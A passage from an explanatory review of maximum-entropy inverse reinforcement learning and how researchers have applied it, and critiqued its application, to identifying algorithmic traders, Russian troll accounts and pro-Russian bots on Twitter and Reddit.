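European law may reverse some of this. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers studying systemic risks in the EU two routes to data (European Commission, 2025). Those who meet certain conditions can get data that is already publicly accessible on the largest platforms, and those who meet further conditions can apply for non-public data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) includes "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" in its examples of non-public data that researchers may request. An exposure history is close to what an analyst would need to tell a reply the account ignored from one it never saw. Applicants have to show that the data are necessary and proportionate to their research, and they may have to analyse them in a secure environment without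 taking a copy.

It is too early to know how much this will yield. In May 2026, regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and the DSA Observatory article describes a rejected application. Access to public data also has problems. Tech Policy Press describes an audit that used test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections to compare what users saw with what platforms' research interfaces returned. The auditors concluded that getting access is only half the challenge.

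Gaps of this kind can change what an account appears to be doing. If an interface omitted the stranger's reply at 8:20, the answer at 8:21 would be recorded as (NT, rp) instead of (RP, rp), and the account would seem to have approached a stranger unprompted. If enough replies were missing, an ordinary user would look indifferent to feedback, which is how Luceri and colleagues characterise the Russian trolls.

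## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward and a policy

Maximum-entropy IRL produces a reward function and a policy from an account's trajectory and transition probabilities. An invented account, simpler than any real one, can serve as an example. It has two states, no feedback (N) and feedback (F), and two actions, post and wait. It posts 80% of the time in both states.

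### Rewards that explain too much

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. A reward that is the same for every action in every state fits any log, because all policies then earn the same total. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb for choosing a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

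This works badly for an account that doesn't always do the same thing. If either posting or waiting gave the invented account even slightly more total reward, including later rewards, the optimal policy would be to choose that action every time. An 80:20 mix is optimal only if the two actions give exactly the same total reward, and in that case every other mix is optimal too.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an actor without knowing its true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the five binary features that Luceri and colleagues use for Twitter:

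$$r(s,a) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \phi_k(s,a)$$

Here $\phi_k(s,a)$ is the value of feature $k$ when the actor takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta_k$ is its weight. A policy's total reward then depends only on how often each feature occurs. Abbeel and Ng discount these counts, so a feature that occurs $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one that occurs now, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A policy with the same discounted counts as the actor earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

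Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks reward weights under which the actor outperforms every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until no weights give the actor more than a small advantage over the best policy in the collection. A mixture of the collected policies then roughly matches the actor's counts. This is enough for a robot car that only has to drive as well as its teacher, but they point out that the algorithm may not recover the teacher's reward.

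However, the blend can describe the actor poorly, because it picks one policy at random at the start and follows it for the whole run. For the invented account, a blend with an 80% chance of picking "always post" and a 20% chance of picking "never post" would give the right average number of posts, but no single run would resemble the account, because each run would either always post or never post.

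### Choosing the most random explanation

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the most random of the many kinds of behaviour that match the counts. Entropy measures this randomness. If an actor chooses among actions with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy of the choice is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is 0 for an actor that always does the same thing, 0.50 for an 80:20 choice, and 0.69 for a 50:50 choice, the maximum for two actions.

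Over ten decisions, the blend of always posting and never posting has an entropy of only 0.50, because its only random choice is made at the start. An account that always posts eight times and then waits twice has an entropy of 0. An account that makes a fresh 80:20 choice between posting and waiting each time has an entropy of 5.0, the highest possible for an average of eight posts in ten decisions, so the method picks this explanation. The method assumes that an account has no habits beyond those the counts require. If the real account waited after every fourth post, and no feature recorded this, the fitted policy would not show it.

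When actions have predictable results, the same principle gives the probability of a whole trajectory:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a trajectory, $f_\zeta$ is the list of its feature counts, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ is its total reward, and $Z(\theta)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

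Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as maximising entropy on the condition that each of the policy's feature counts equals the observed one. Solving this problem also produces the reward, because the standard method attaches a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each condition, and these multipliers are the reward weights $\theta$. The reward measures how far the account's behaviour departs from chance. Roughly, a feature gets a large positive weight if an account acting at random would show it much less often than the observed account does, and a weight near zero if random behaviour already produces about the right count.

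Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories causes problems when actions have uncertain outcomes, as they do on a social platform, where other people decide how to respond. Suppose that the invented account gets feedback half the time after a post and a tenth of the time after a wait. What follows a post is then harder to predict, so maximising trajectory entropy would lead us to predict that an account with no preferences posts about 59% of the time. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a bias toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues handled random outcomes approximately, by assuming that they have little effect on behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for the drivers they studied on a road network, but much less so for replies on Twitter.

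Ziebart's later work uses *causal entropy* instead, which adds up only the randomness in the actor's own choices:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories the policy would produce. "Causal" means that each action depends only on states up to that moment, according to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). Troll researchers have sometimes mixed the two kinds of entropy. Schneider and colleagues write their objective with the entropy of the whole trajectory, but they compute the policy by soft value iteration, which normally goes with the causal version.

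### From a reward to a policy

Suppose for a moment that the analyst already knows the reward. Three equations then determine the policy, and the first two are called the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states with the transition probabilities $T$. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The last equation turns these values into probabilities. If posting has a $Q$ that is 1 higher than that of waiting, the account posts 2.7 times as often as it waits. Subtracting $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

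In ordinary reinforcement learning, $V(s)$ is the largest $Q$ available in the state. The "soft" version is always a little higher, and it rises when a state offers several good options. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a road before they split. A model that values each first step by the best route beyond it gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third, because having two good continuations adds $\ln 2$ to the value of the shared road, which makes a driver twice as likely to take it as the separate route.

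Gleave and Toyer use the randomness in the policy to model an imperfect actor's mistakes. Economists use the same equations but explain the randomness differently. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), each action brings the modelled reward plus a random shock that the analyst can't see, and the actor picks the action with the highest total value at that moment. For a social media user, the shock might be a phone call or an unusually annoying headline. Both explanations give the same fitted model, so an analyst can't tell from the fit whether an account waited by mistake or for a good reason.

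### Fitting the reward

In practice the analyst doesn't know the reward, so the algorithm guesses one and corrects it:

1. Give every weight $\theta_k$ a starting value, such as zero, and compute the reward of each state-action pair.
2. Run soft value iteration: set $V(s)$ to zero in every state, compute $Q$ from $V$, compute $V$ from $Q$, and repeat until the values barely change.
3. Compute the policy from $Q$ and $V$.
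4. Work out how often an account with this policy would visit each state-action pair. Begin with the probability of each starting state, use the policy and the transition probabilities to find the probabilities one step later, and continue step by step, adding up the discounted visits.
5. Subtract these expected visits from the visits in the account's real trajectory.
6. Raise the weights of features that the account showed more often than expected, and lower the weights of features that it showed less often.
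7. Recompute the rewards and go back to step 2, until the differences are negligible. The last reward and the last policy are the output.

As a formula, the update in step 6 is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \alpha \sum_{s,a} \big[\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big]\, \phi_k(s,a)$$

where $\rho_E(s,a)$ is the observed number of discounted visits to the pair, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number under the current policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

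The sum is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the direction to change the weights to make the observed behaviour more probable fastest. Ziebart and colleagues point out that maximising entropy while matching the counts is equivalent to finding the weights that make the observed trajectories most likely. When actions have predictable results, this problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck on weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

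### The invented account with a discount factor of 0

With a discount factor of 0, the future drops out of the equations and $Q(s,a)$ equals $r(s,a)$. Dividing the probability of posting by the probability of waiting gives

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} = e^{\,r(\text{post}) - r(\text{wait})}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(\text{post}) - r(\text{wait}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386$$

The calculation is the same in both states. The algorithm gets to this number gradually. The table shows its progress with a single feature, which is 1 for posting and 0 for waiting, a step size of 4, and counts averaged per decision:

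| Round | Weight on posting | Predicted share of posts | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| 2 | 1.200 | 76.9% | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1.326 | 79.0% | 1.0 point |
| 4 | 1.365 | 79.7% | 0.3 points |
| Limit | 1.386 | 80.0% | 0 |

Here the method returns the logarithm of the ratio of posts to waits, which we could have calculated from the counts without a Markov decision process. Something similar holds at any discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if each state-action pair may have its own reward, the logarithm of the observed policy is always one of the rewards that reproduce the behaviour exactly.

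The size of the reward gap reflects how consistent an account is. The gap is 2.94 for an account that posts 95% of the time and 4.60 for one that posts 99% of the time. In this example, a high reward only measures how regularly the user takes the action, although Luceri and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the user is very motivated to take it.

### What a positive discount factor adds

When the discount factor is positive, the value of an action also depends on the transition probabilities, which depend on how everyone else on the platform behaves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, posting leads to feedback half the time and waiting leads to it a tenth of the time, and we add a feature that is 1 whenever the account is in state F. Posting then raises the chance of feedback by 40 percentage points, so some of its value can come from that feedback.

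With exact counts and both weights starting at zero, the algorithm gives posting a weight of 1.23 and feedback a weight of 0.44. The total advantage of posting is $1.23 + 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.44$, which is again 1.386 with unrounded weights, so the policy is still 80:20. Other pairs of weights with the same total would fit equally well.

For another account with the same habits, whose posts bring no more feedback than its silence does, IRL infers a reward of 1.386 for posting and 0 for feedback. At a discount factor of 0, IRL could not tell the two accounts apart, but here it infers different rewards because other people respond to them differently. This could help a classifier if trolls and ordinary users get different responses. However, a difference between accounts' audiences can also look like a difference in their motives. The Twitter encodings make this problem worse because they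 treat every response as a consequence of the account's latest action.

Only this forward-looking part of the calculation can determine the weight of a state, because adding the same amount to the reward for every action in state F doesn't change what the account does in F but makes F more worth reaching. In the encoding that Luceri and colleagues use for Twitter, silence has no feature of its own, so the reward for staying silent after a reply is the weight on having received a reply. It therefore reflects how strongly an account appears to seek replies more than how readily it ignores them, and it depends heavily on the sparse transition estimates. Of the twelve rewards, this one was the most useful to their classifier.

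### Rewards from a neural network

A weighted sum can't make tweeting especially rewarding after a reply unless somebody adds a feature for that combination. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the sum with a neural network that computes the reward from the features. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. In step 6, the differences between observed and expected visits pass back through the network and adjust its weights. The objective is differentiable without approximations, so standard methods for training networks apply. The network can also learn its own features from input such as a map, so the analyst doesn't have to design them by hand.

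Luceri and colleagues tested a weighted-sum reward and a neural-network reward on Twitter data. They passed the inferred rewards to eight standard classifiers, six of which performed better with the weighted sum. The best classifier reached an AUC of 89.1% with the weighted sum and 83.3% with the network. One likely reason is that a network can give each of the twelve state-action pairs a separate reward, and a short history contains too little data to estimate twelve numbers well.

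Schneider and colleagues use the neural version on Reddit, with a reward that depends only on the state. There are twelve states, so a list of twelve numbers could represent any such reward, and the network adds no flexibility. Most of the states describe the account's own last action, so rewarding a state mostly means rewarding the action that led to it.

### Skipping the reward

An analyst who only needs a policy can leave out the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that acts in a simulation of the platform. The other, the discriminator, looks at a state-action pair and estimates the probability that it came from the real account. The discriminator learns to tell real pairs from simulated ones, and the policy learns to fool it:

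$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ln D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ln(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate, one average is over real pairs and the other is over simulated pairs, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much the method favours randomness.

Suppose the policy for the invented account starts at 50:50, and the discriminator is given 100 real decisions, 80 of them posts, and 100 simulated ones, 50 of them posts. Its best estimate of the probability that a post is real is 80/130, or 62%. For a wait, it is 20/70, or 29%. Because the discriminator rates posts as more likely to be real, the policy learns to post more. Once the policy posts 80% of the time, the discriminator's best estimate is 50% for either action, and training no longer changes the policy, apart from a slight pull back toward 50:50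 if $\lambda$ is above zero.

At that point the discriminator outputs the same value for every input, so an analyst can't read a reward from it. For this reason, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classes GAIL as imitation learning rather than IRL, although both try to make the learned behaviour match the observed behaviour.

The simplest kind of imitation, behaviour cloning, looks for the policy that gives the observed actions the highest probability. When the policy is a table, the answer is the empirical policy:

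$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the account took action $a$ in state $s$. Counting requires no transition probabilities, discount factor or training, and it gives 80:20 for the invented account.

If an account has never received a disagreeing reply, it has no counts for that state, and the formula for the empirical policy becomes zero divided by zero. Schneider and colleagues note that the empirical policy generalises weakly to unseen states and varies a lot when data are scarce. IRL and GAIL fill in the missing rows, but the entries are guesses, possibly sensible ones, inferred from the account's behaviour in other states. In the Twitter scheme, for example, the weighted sum applies an account's preference for tweeting over retweeting to states the account has never been in.

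### One model per account

The first application of maximum-entropy IRL used far more data than a typical account supplies. Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and described routes by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. They learned one set of feature weights for all the drivers from roughly 1,850 trips. On 7,403 other trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

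Luceri and colleagues instead fit a separate model to each account. An account that only just meets their minimum yields only ten to twenty state-action pairs. By comparison, with five features and a discount factor of 0.9, a theorem by Abbeel and Ng requires about 5,300 trajectories to guarantee, with 95% probability, that an imitator's total reward falls short of the actor's by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward. This guarantee covers the worst case, and real problems usually need far fewer trajectories, but each account supplies only one.

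In the two-state example, if the account's true rate of posting is 80% and the analyst sees 20 decisions, the estimated reward gap will typically fall between about 0.3 and 2.5, which correspond to posting 57% and 92% of the time. An account with a true rate of 60% could easily produce the same estimate as one with a true rate of 80%.

Splitting the decisions among several states makes the problem worse. If the analyst sees only seven decisions in state F, there is a 21% chance that all seven are posts. The observed rate is then 100%, and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. If posting in that state had its own weight, the algorithm would raise that weight every round until the analyst stopped the algorithm. The inferred reward would then depend on the number of rounds, or on any penalty the analyst had set to keep weights small.

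This may partly explain why Schneider and colleagues found their results "highly sensitive" to training settings. In one series of runs, a classifier using the IRL policies had an F1 score, averaged over trolls and ordinary users, of 0.893 after 500 rounds of training and 0.932 after 1,500. With a strong penalty on the network's weights, the score after 1,500 rounds fell to 0.851. Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 made almost no difference. An analyst with labelled accounts can try many settings and keep the best, as Schneider and colleagues did, but it's less clear which settings to use on a new campaign.

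Longer histories should reduce the noise, and Luceri and colleagues did get better results when they raised the minimum number of events. But discounting can give much of a long history little weight. Schneider and colleagues' formula for observed visits discounts them from the start of the trajectory. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight, so an account's next thousand actions would together carry only about 10%.

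### From a model of one account to a classifier

Fitting the model produces a short list of numbers for each account, and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled accounts uses those numbers to predict the labels of other accounts.

Luceri and colleagues use the twelve rewards as the classifier's inputs. Because five weights determine all twelve, many of the rewards carry overlapping information, so the importance a classifier assigns to any one of them is hard to interpret. Their best classifier, AdaBoost, added up the votes of 500 simple rules.

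Schneider and colleagues use the policy instead. They list the probability of each of the six actions in each of the twelve states, which gives 72 numbers per account, and pass these to a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) or to XGBoost (which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors). They do this for the empirical policy, GAIL and IRL. Their IRL method estimates a reward and uses it to compute a policy, but the classifier receives only the policy.

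Noisy reward estimates can still classify accounts if the groups are far apart. Suppose trolls post in 95% of their decisions and ordinary users in 40%. Their true reward gaps are 2.94 and −0.41, and even with 20 decisions per account, the estimates for the two groups would rarely overlap. If the true rates were 80% and 70%, the estimates would overlap too much to separate the groups reliably.

A decision tree splits data by whether a number is above or below a threshold. With two actions and a discount factor of 0, the reward gap between posting and waiting exceeds 1.386 exactly when the account posts more than 80% of the time, so giving a tree rewards instead of frequencies doesn't help. IRL can improve on a frequency table only through how it uses other people's responses, smooths small counts, or fills in states that the account rarely visits.

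## Early uses on trading programs and Twitter propaganda accounts

Researchers used IRL to tell traders apart in financial markets several years before anyone tried it on Twitter trolls. Most of the traders were computer programs, while the trolls were people.

### Trading programs

A regulator of a futures market can see every order an account places, changes or cancels, but not the strategy behind them. In *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (2012), Yang, Paddrik and colleagues tried to infer the strategy with IRL. They simulated trading in E-Mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that track an index of large American companies. The states described how far buy orders outweighed sell orders at two price levels, and how many contracts the trader held. Using the inferred rewards, they distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than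 90% accuracy.

In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (2015), Yang, Qiao and colleagues used a month of real order records from the same market. A simulated program can run until it has shown what it does in every situation, but records of real traders leave some situations out. Each state combined the balance of orders at four price levels and the trader's holdings. Each of these five numbers could be low, normal or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states, and a trader had 22 possible actions. They chose the ten busiest accounts to get high-frequency traders, and inferred a reward function from each of 80 two-hour samples per account. For every pair of accounts, a classifier then predicted which one a sample came from.

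The 2012 method was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It assumes that a trader has a single best action in each state, but real traders didn't behave that way. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the trader's most common action in a state made up only 26% of the actions taken there. A newer method was right 96.5% of the time. It treats the actions a trader takes most often in a state as preferred to the rest. It also assumes that similar states have similar rewards, so it can estimate rewards for states the trader never visited.

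The 96.5% is probably too high. Each day's two morning samples shared an hour of trading, as did its two afternoon samples, and the researchers randomly assigned 60 samples to training and 20 to testing. About three quarters of the test samples would therefore have shared half their trading with a training sample. The older method had the same advantage and still did badly, so the overlap can't explain the whole difference between the methods.

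Recognising an account is also different from working out its objective. Yang and colleagues had no true labels for the traders' strategies, so they grouped the accounts by their inferred rewards and compared the groups with charts of each account's trading volume and closing position. The newer method separated three of the ten accounts from the rest. Their closing positions varied widely, and the researchers judged them to be opportunistic traders. The grouping is plausible, but the evidence for it was visible in the charts without IRL.

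### From Reddit users to Russian trolls

On social media, the first question was how other people's responses affect what someone does next. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, studied 1,696 Reddit users who had made about 175,000 contributions across 7,037 subreddits. In their model, each user has a propensity $q_k$ to post in subreddit $k$ and chooses among subreddits in proportion to these numbers. After each contribution, the propensities change:

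$$q_k \leftarrow (1-\varphi)\,q_k + (1-\varepsilon)\,R\,c_k + \varepsilon\,R\,q^0_k$$

Here $R$ is the reward from the contribution, a weighted sum of the votes and replies it received plus a fixed amount for its type. The weights are the same for all users. The term $c_k$ is 1 for the subreddit where the user posted and 0 for all others. The forgetting rate $\varphi$ shrinks the effect of older experience. A share $\varepsilon$ of the reward, which came out at about a third, goes back to the user's original interests $q^0_k$.

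This model predicted users' next choice of subreddit better than all the simpler models, including those that used only a user's most recent posts. Votes had more influence than replies, possibly because some replies are hostile. The fixed amount was also large, so users tended to go back to subreddits where they had posted, whatever the response. Das and Lavoie couldn't determine whether posting had strengthened the users' interest or only revealed it.

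They then used the model to simulate fake accounts that tried to make an unpopular community active by upvoting every new comment. A small group that did this for long enough could make the community self-sustaining among 100 simulated users. The encodings used for trolls leave out votes, so they would capture little of such a campaign.

Das and Lavoie model users who learn from feedback and change their behaviour as they receive it. Luceri and colleagues, who applied maximum-entropy IRL to Twitter in 2020, instead fit one fixed reward function to an account's whole history. They adopted the idea that feedback motivates ordinary users. Someone who posts as a job might care less about feedback, and the inferred rewards might then differ.

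Their trolls worked for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Luceri and colleagues say they were looking for accounts that humans control without automation. The trolls came from a list of 2,752 accounts that the US Congress released, and the ordinary users came from a collection of tweets containing election keywords, along with other tweets by the same people. After dropping accounts with little activity, they had 342 trolls and 1,981 ordinary users.

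The researchers first tried clickstream clustering, an existing method that groups accounts with similar sequences of actions without using labels. Trolls made up 14.7% of all accounts and between 13.8% and 17.1% of the accounts in each of four of the five resulting groups, so membership in one of these four was almost no help in identifying trolls. In the fifth group, whose members replied unusually often, only 5% were trolls.

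Luceri and colleagues concluded that they needed to consider feedback as well as actions. But the IRL approach also used labels, which the clustering did not. It passed each account's twelve inferred rewards to a classifier trained on labelled trolls. The clustering's failure therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained on actions alone would have failed.

To keep the two classes roughly equal in size, the researchers compared the trolls with a fifth of the ordinary users at a time, and they tested on accounts held out from training. The best combination, maximum-entropy IRL with the AdaBoost classifier (AUC 89.1%), correctly identified 79.5% of the trolls and 83.2% of the ordinary users. Luceri and colleagues describe this as a conservative classifier that mainly avoids false alarms. But at those rates, it would catch about 272 of the 342 trolls and wrongly flag about 333 of the 1,981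 ordinary users.

### Whether the trolls ignored feedback

The rewards seemed to support the idea about motivation. On average, trolls had a higher reward than ordinary users for posting an original tweet in all three states: after a retweet, after a reply or mention, and after no response. Ordinary users placed more weight on being retweeted. Luceri and colleagues infer that the trolls concentrated on spreading their own content whatever others did, while ordinary users cared more about others' esteem.

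The first half of this conclusion follows partly from the model's design, which gives tweeting the same weight in every state. If a troll was especially keen to tweet only after being retweeted, the model would assign it a moderately higher preference for tweeting in all three states. The model would therefore assign a high reward for tweeting "regardless of feedback" to many accounts that did pay attention to feedback.

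In a 2023 study, Ezzeddine and colleagues classified the same accounts without inferring a reward. They split each account's history into stretches of 50 to 200 state-action pairs and trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequential data, to predict whether a stretch came from a troll. Its AUC was about 99%. When they removed the feedback and kept only the actions, the AUC fell to about 82% and the network identified almost none of the trolls' stretches. They concluded that feedback is essential and that trolls may react to it differently from other users.

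The near-total failure to identify trolls from actions alone looks like a problem with the threshold. In that version of the data, ordinary users had about twelve times as many stretches as trolls, so a classifier that labeled every stretch ordinary would be right 92% of the time, which is the accuracy Ezzeddine and colleagues report. An AUC of 82% means the actions contained useful information, even if the network's yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

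The feedback may also have helped for a simpler reason than the trolls' reactions to it. In stretches of 50 pairs, the trolls' histories filled 64,984 stretches with feedback and only 7,709 without it. The version without feedback leaves out every pair in which the account did nothing, so about 88% of the trolls' pairs must have been silences after somebody responded to them. The same calculation gives 8% for ordinary users.

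A network could distinguish many trolls from other users by counting silences, but this encoding automatically records many silences for an account with a large audience. Trolls may have had more silences because their tweets drew many more retweets, or because the data captured more of the responses to them than to other users. A few very popular trolls could also account for most of the difference. In each case, the network would be detecting how others treated the account, which is weak evidence of what its operator wanted.

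The 99% accuracy may also be inflated by how the data were split. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe dividing the stretches into training and test sets, but don't mention keeping all of one account's stretches in the same set. If an account appeared in both, the network could have done well partly by recognising individual accounts. The researchers call the accuracy surprisingly high and expected it to be lower in a harder setting.

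Better evidence that the trolls broadcast more than they conversed comes from a simpler analysis. Ezzeddine and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each account had ever produced, and the accounts fell into three groups:

| What accounts in the group do | Share of trolls | Share of ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet or stay silent, whatever the feedback | 75% | 49% |
| Tweet when there is no feedback, or retweet whatever the feedback | 19% | 30% |
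| Tweet, reply to or mention others, whatever the feedback | 6% | 20% |

Trolls were less than a third as likely as ordinary users to be in the conversational group. But about half of the ordinary users were in the same group as most of the trolls, so posting without joining discussions is by itself a poor sign of manipulation.

### Scoring whole accounts

Ezzeddine and colleagues classified each account by moving a window of 200 pairs along its history, one pair at a time. The account's Troll Score was the share of windows that the LSTM attributed to a troll. About 95% of ordinary users scored 0.02 or less, and 80% of trolls scored at least 0.8. Trolls in the small conversational group tended to score lower, with 60% below 0.8.

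The researchers then chose the threshold that worked best on part of the accounts and tested it on the rest. They compared the result with the IRL method and with two earlier detectors that other teams had built around the trolls' language, one of which also used profile information. They repeated the comparison on accounts from the 2020 US election. The AUCs were:

| Method | Russian trolls, 2016 | Several countries' campaigns, 2020 |
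|---|---|---|
| Troll Score | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| Rewards from IRL | 89.1% | 81.8% |
| Language | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Language and profile | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The Troll Score had only a slightly higher AUC than IRL on the Russian trolls, but its accuracy was clearly higher, at 90.6% against 83.0%. An LSTM that never estimates a reward could thus detect trolls at least as well, possibly because it can use any pattern in the order of events, while IRL reduces an account's whole history to twelve numbers.

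Both language-based detectors did far better than either behavioural method. Ezzeddine and colleagues think this is probably because the trolls were Russian speakers who misused English words in characteristic ways, even when fluent. They still argue for using behaviour, because a language model can easily remove such mistakes, whereas ordinary behaviour is harder to imitate.

The first part of that argument is convincing, since a model can rewrite a post so that it no longer reads as if a Russian speaker wrote it. The second part was a prediction. The 2016 trolls were people, and the experiment included no posts that a language model had rewritten and no accounts that one ran. It showed that behaviour was the weaker signal when people wrote the posts, but it didn't test how much of that signal would remain if a model wrote them.

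Ezzeddine and colleagues used accounts from 2020 to test whether the approach worked beyond Russia. They found 145 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, most of them connected to Iran, Cuba and Uganda, and compared them with 400 randomly chosen users. Some of the 145 may have been automated. The researchers had only tweets that mentioned election keywords, so they missed much of what each account did.

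The AUC fell by 10 points for the Troll Score and 7 for IRL, the two behavioural methods, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the two language-based detectors. The missing activity may explain this, because gaps damage a sequence more than a sample of someone's writing. But the result doesn't support the hope that behaviour carries over between campaigns better than language does. About 90% of the accounts' tweets were in English, so the language-based detectors also avoided the disadvantage they would have in a multilingual campaign.

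IRL had a slightly higher AUC than the Troll Score this time, but it caught fewer of the campaign accounts (73.4% against 81.4%) and more of its flags were wrong. The researchers seem to have retrained their classifier on the 2020 data. If so, the test shows that the same method can work on other countries' campaigns when labelled examples are available. It wouldn't show whether a detector trained on Russian trolls could recognise Iranian ones, which a platform facing a new campaign would want to know.

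Luceri and colleagues explained in 2020 why such tests are difficult. Their own data covered one election and one organisation. To go further, researchers need trolls that a platform or government has publicly identified, and ordinary users from the same country who discuss the same subjects. Twitter's public archives of state-backed accounts contained only those accounts' posts and left out the ordinary users and responses that the method requires. To fill this gap, Ezzeddine and colleagues searched for the archived accounts in a separate collection of election tweets, but they chose their ordinary users at random and didn't match them to the campaigns by country. A classifier can then separate the two groups by country or profession rather than by whether they are trolls.

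### Bots and humans after the invasion of Ukraine

Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023) used IRL to describe propaganda accounts instead of detecting them. They began with 349,455 tweets that 132,131 accounts posted between February and July 2022 with hashtags such as #IStandWithPutin. Some of these accounts may have belonged to people who sincerely supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine rather than to trolls, and the data don't show who, if anyone, was directing the accounts.

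Geissler and Feuerriegel kept 1,054 English-language accounts with at least five messages and at least five retweets or replies from others. Botometer, the bot detector that later missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts, had scores for 642 of them and classified 11% of those as bots, which gives about 71 bots and 571 humans. They then fitted a separate model to each account and compared the average rewards of the two groups.

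Both bots and humans had high rewards in the state of having just been retweeted. Bots also had high rewards for tweeting and retweeting in every other state. Bots' rewards were higher after a supportive reply than after an opposing one, and the reverse was true for humans. Geissler and Feuerriegel infer that the bots were trying to make pro-Russian messages go viral, perhaps by supporting one another and pushing hashtags into Twitter's list of trending topics. They think the humans used other people's retweets to spread their messages and were more willing to argue with critics.

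The preference for tweeting and retweeting is better supported than the result about replies, although counting each account's actions might have shown it too. The result about replies is harder to interpret because a supportive reply adds the same amount to the reward for all four actions, including doing nothing. A higher reward after support therefore doesn't mean that a bot was more likely to act. At most, it means the bot behaved as if supportive replies were worth getting.

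The researchers also had few replies to learn from. They collected 13,919 replies and mentions, or about 13 per account, and their classifier labelled only a quarter of them supportive. So for a typical account, the reward for a supportive reply is estimated from three or four events. Averaging removes much of the resulting noise for the 571 humans, but less for the 71 bots.

The division into bots and humans is also uncertain. When Geissler and Feuerriegel checked 2,661 accounts with a second tool, Bot Sentinel, the two tools gave the same label to 62% of them. Two unrelated tools would match about that often by chance if each labelled a quarter of the accounts as bots. Bot Sentinel is also designed to detect trolls and coordinated accounts, which explains some of the disagreement. The main pattern held under Bot Sentinel's labels: bots had even higher rewards for retweeting, and humans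 had slightly higher rewards for replying.

Even if the labels are right, the difference may reflect the bots' limits rather than their operators' strategy. These accounts posted their tweets before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few bots could have kept up an argument with a critic. IRL would assign a bot a low reward for replying whether its operator saw no point in replies or wanted it to debate but had to settle for tweets and retweets.

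## Inferred policies, action counts and text compared on Reddit

On Twitter, detectors that used the trolls' language did far better than those that used only their behaviour. On Reddit, Schneider and colleagues found that behaviour identified Russian trolls somewhat better than text did. They also found that a table of how often each account took each action worked as well as the policies that IRL infers, a comparison the Twitter studies did not make.

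### The experiment

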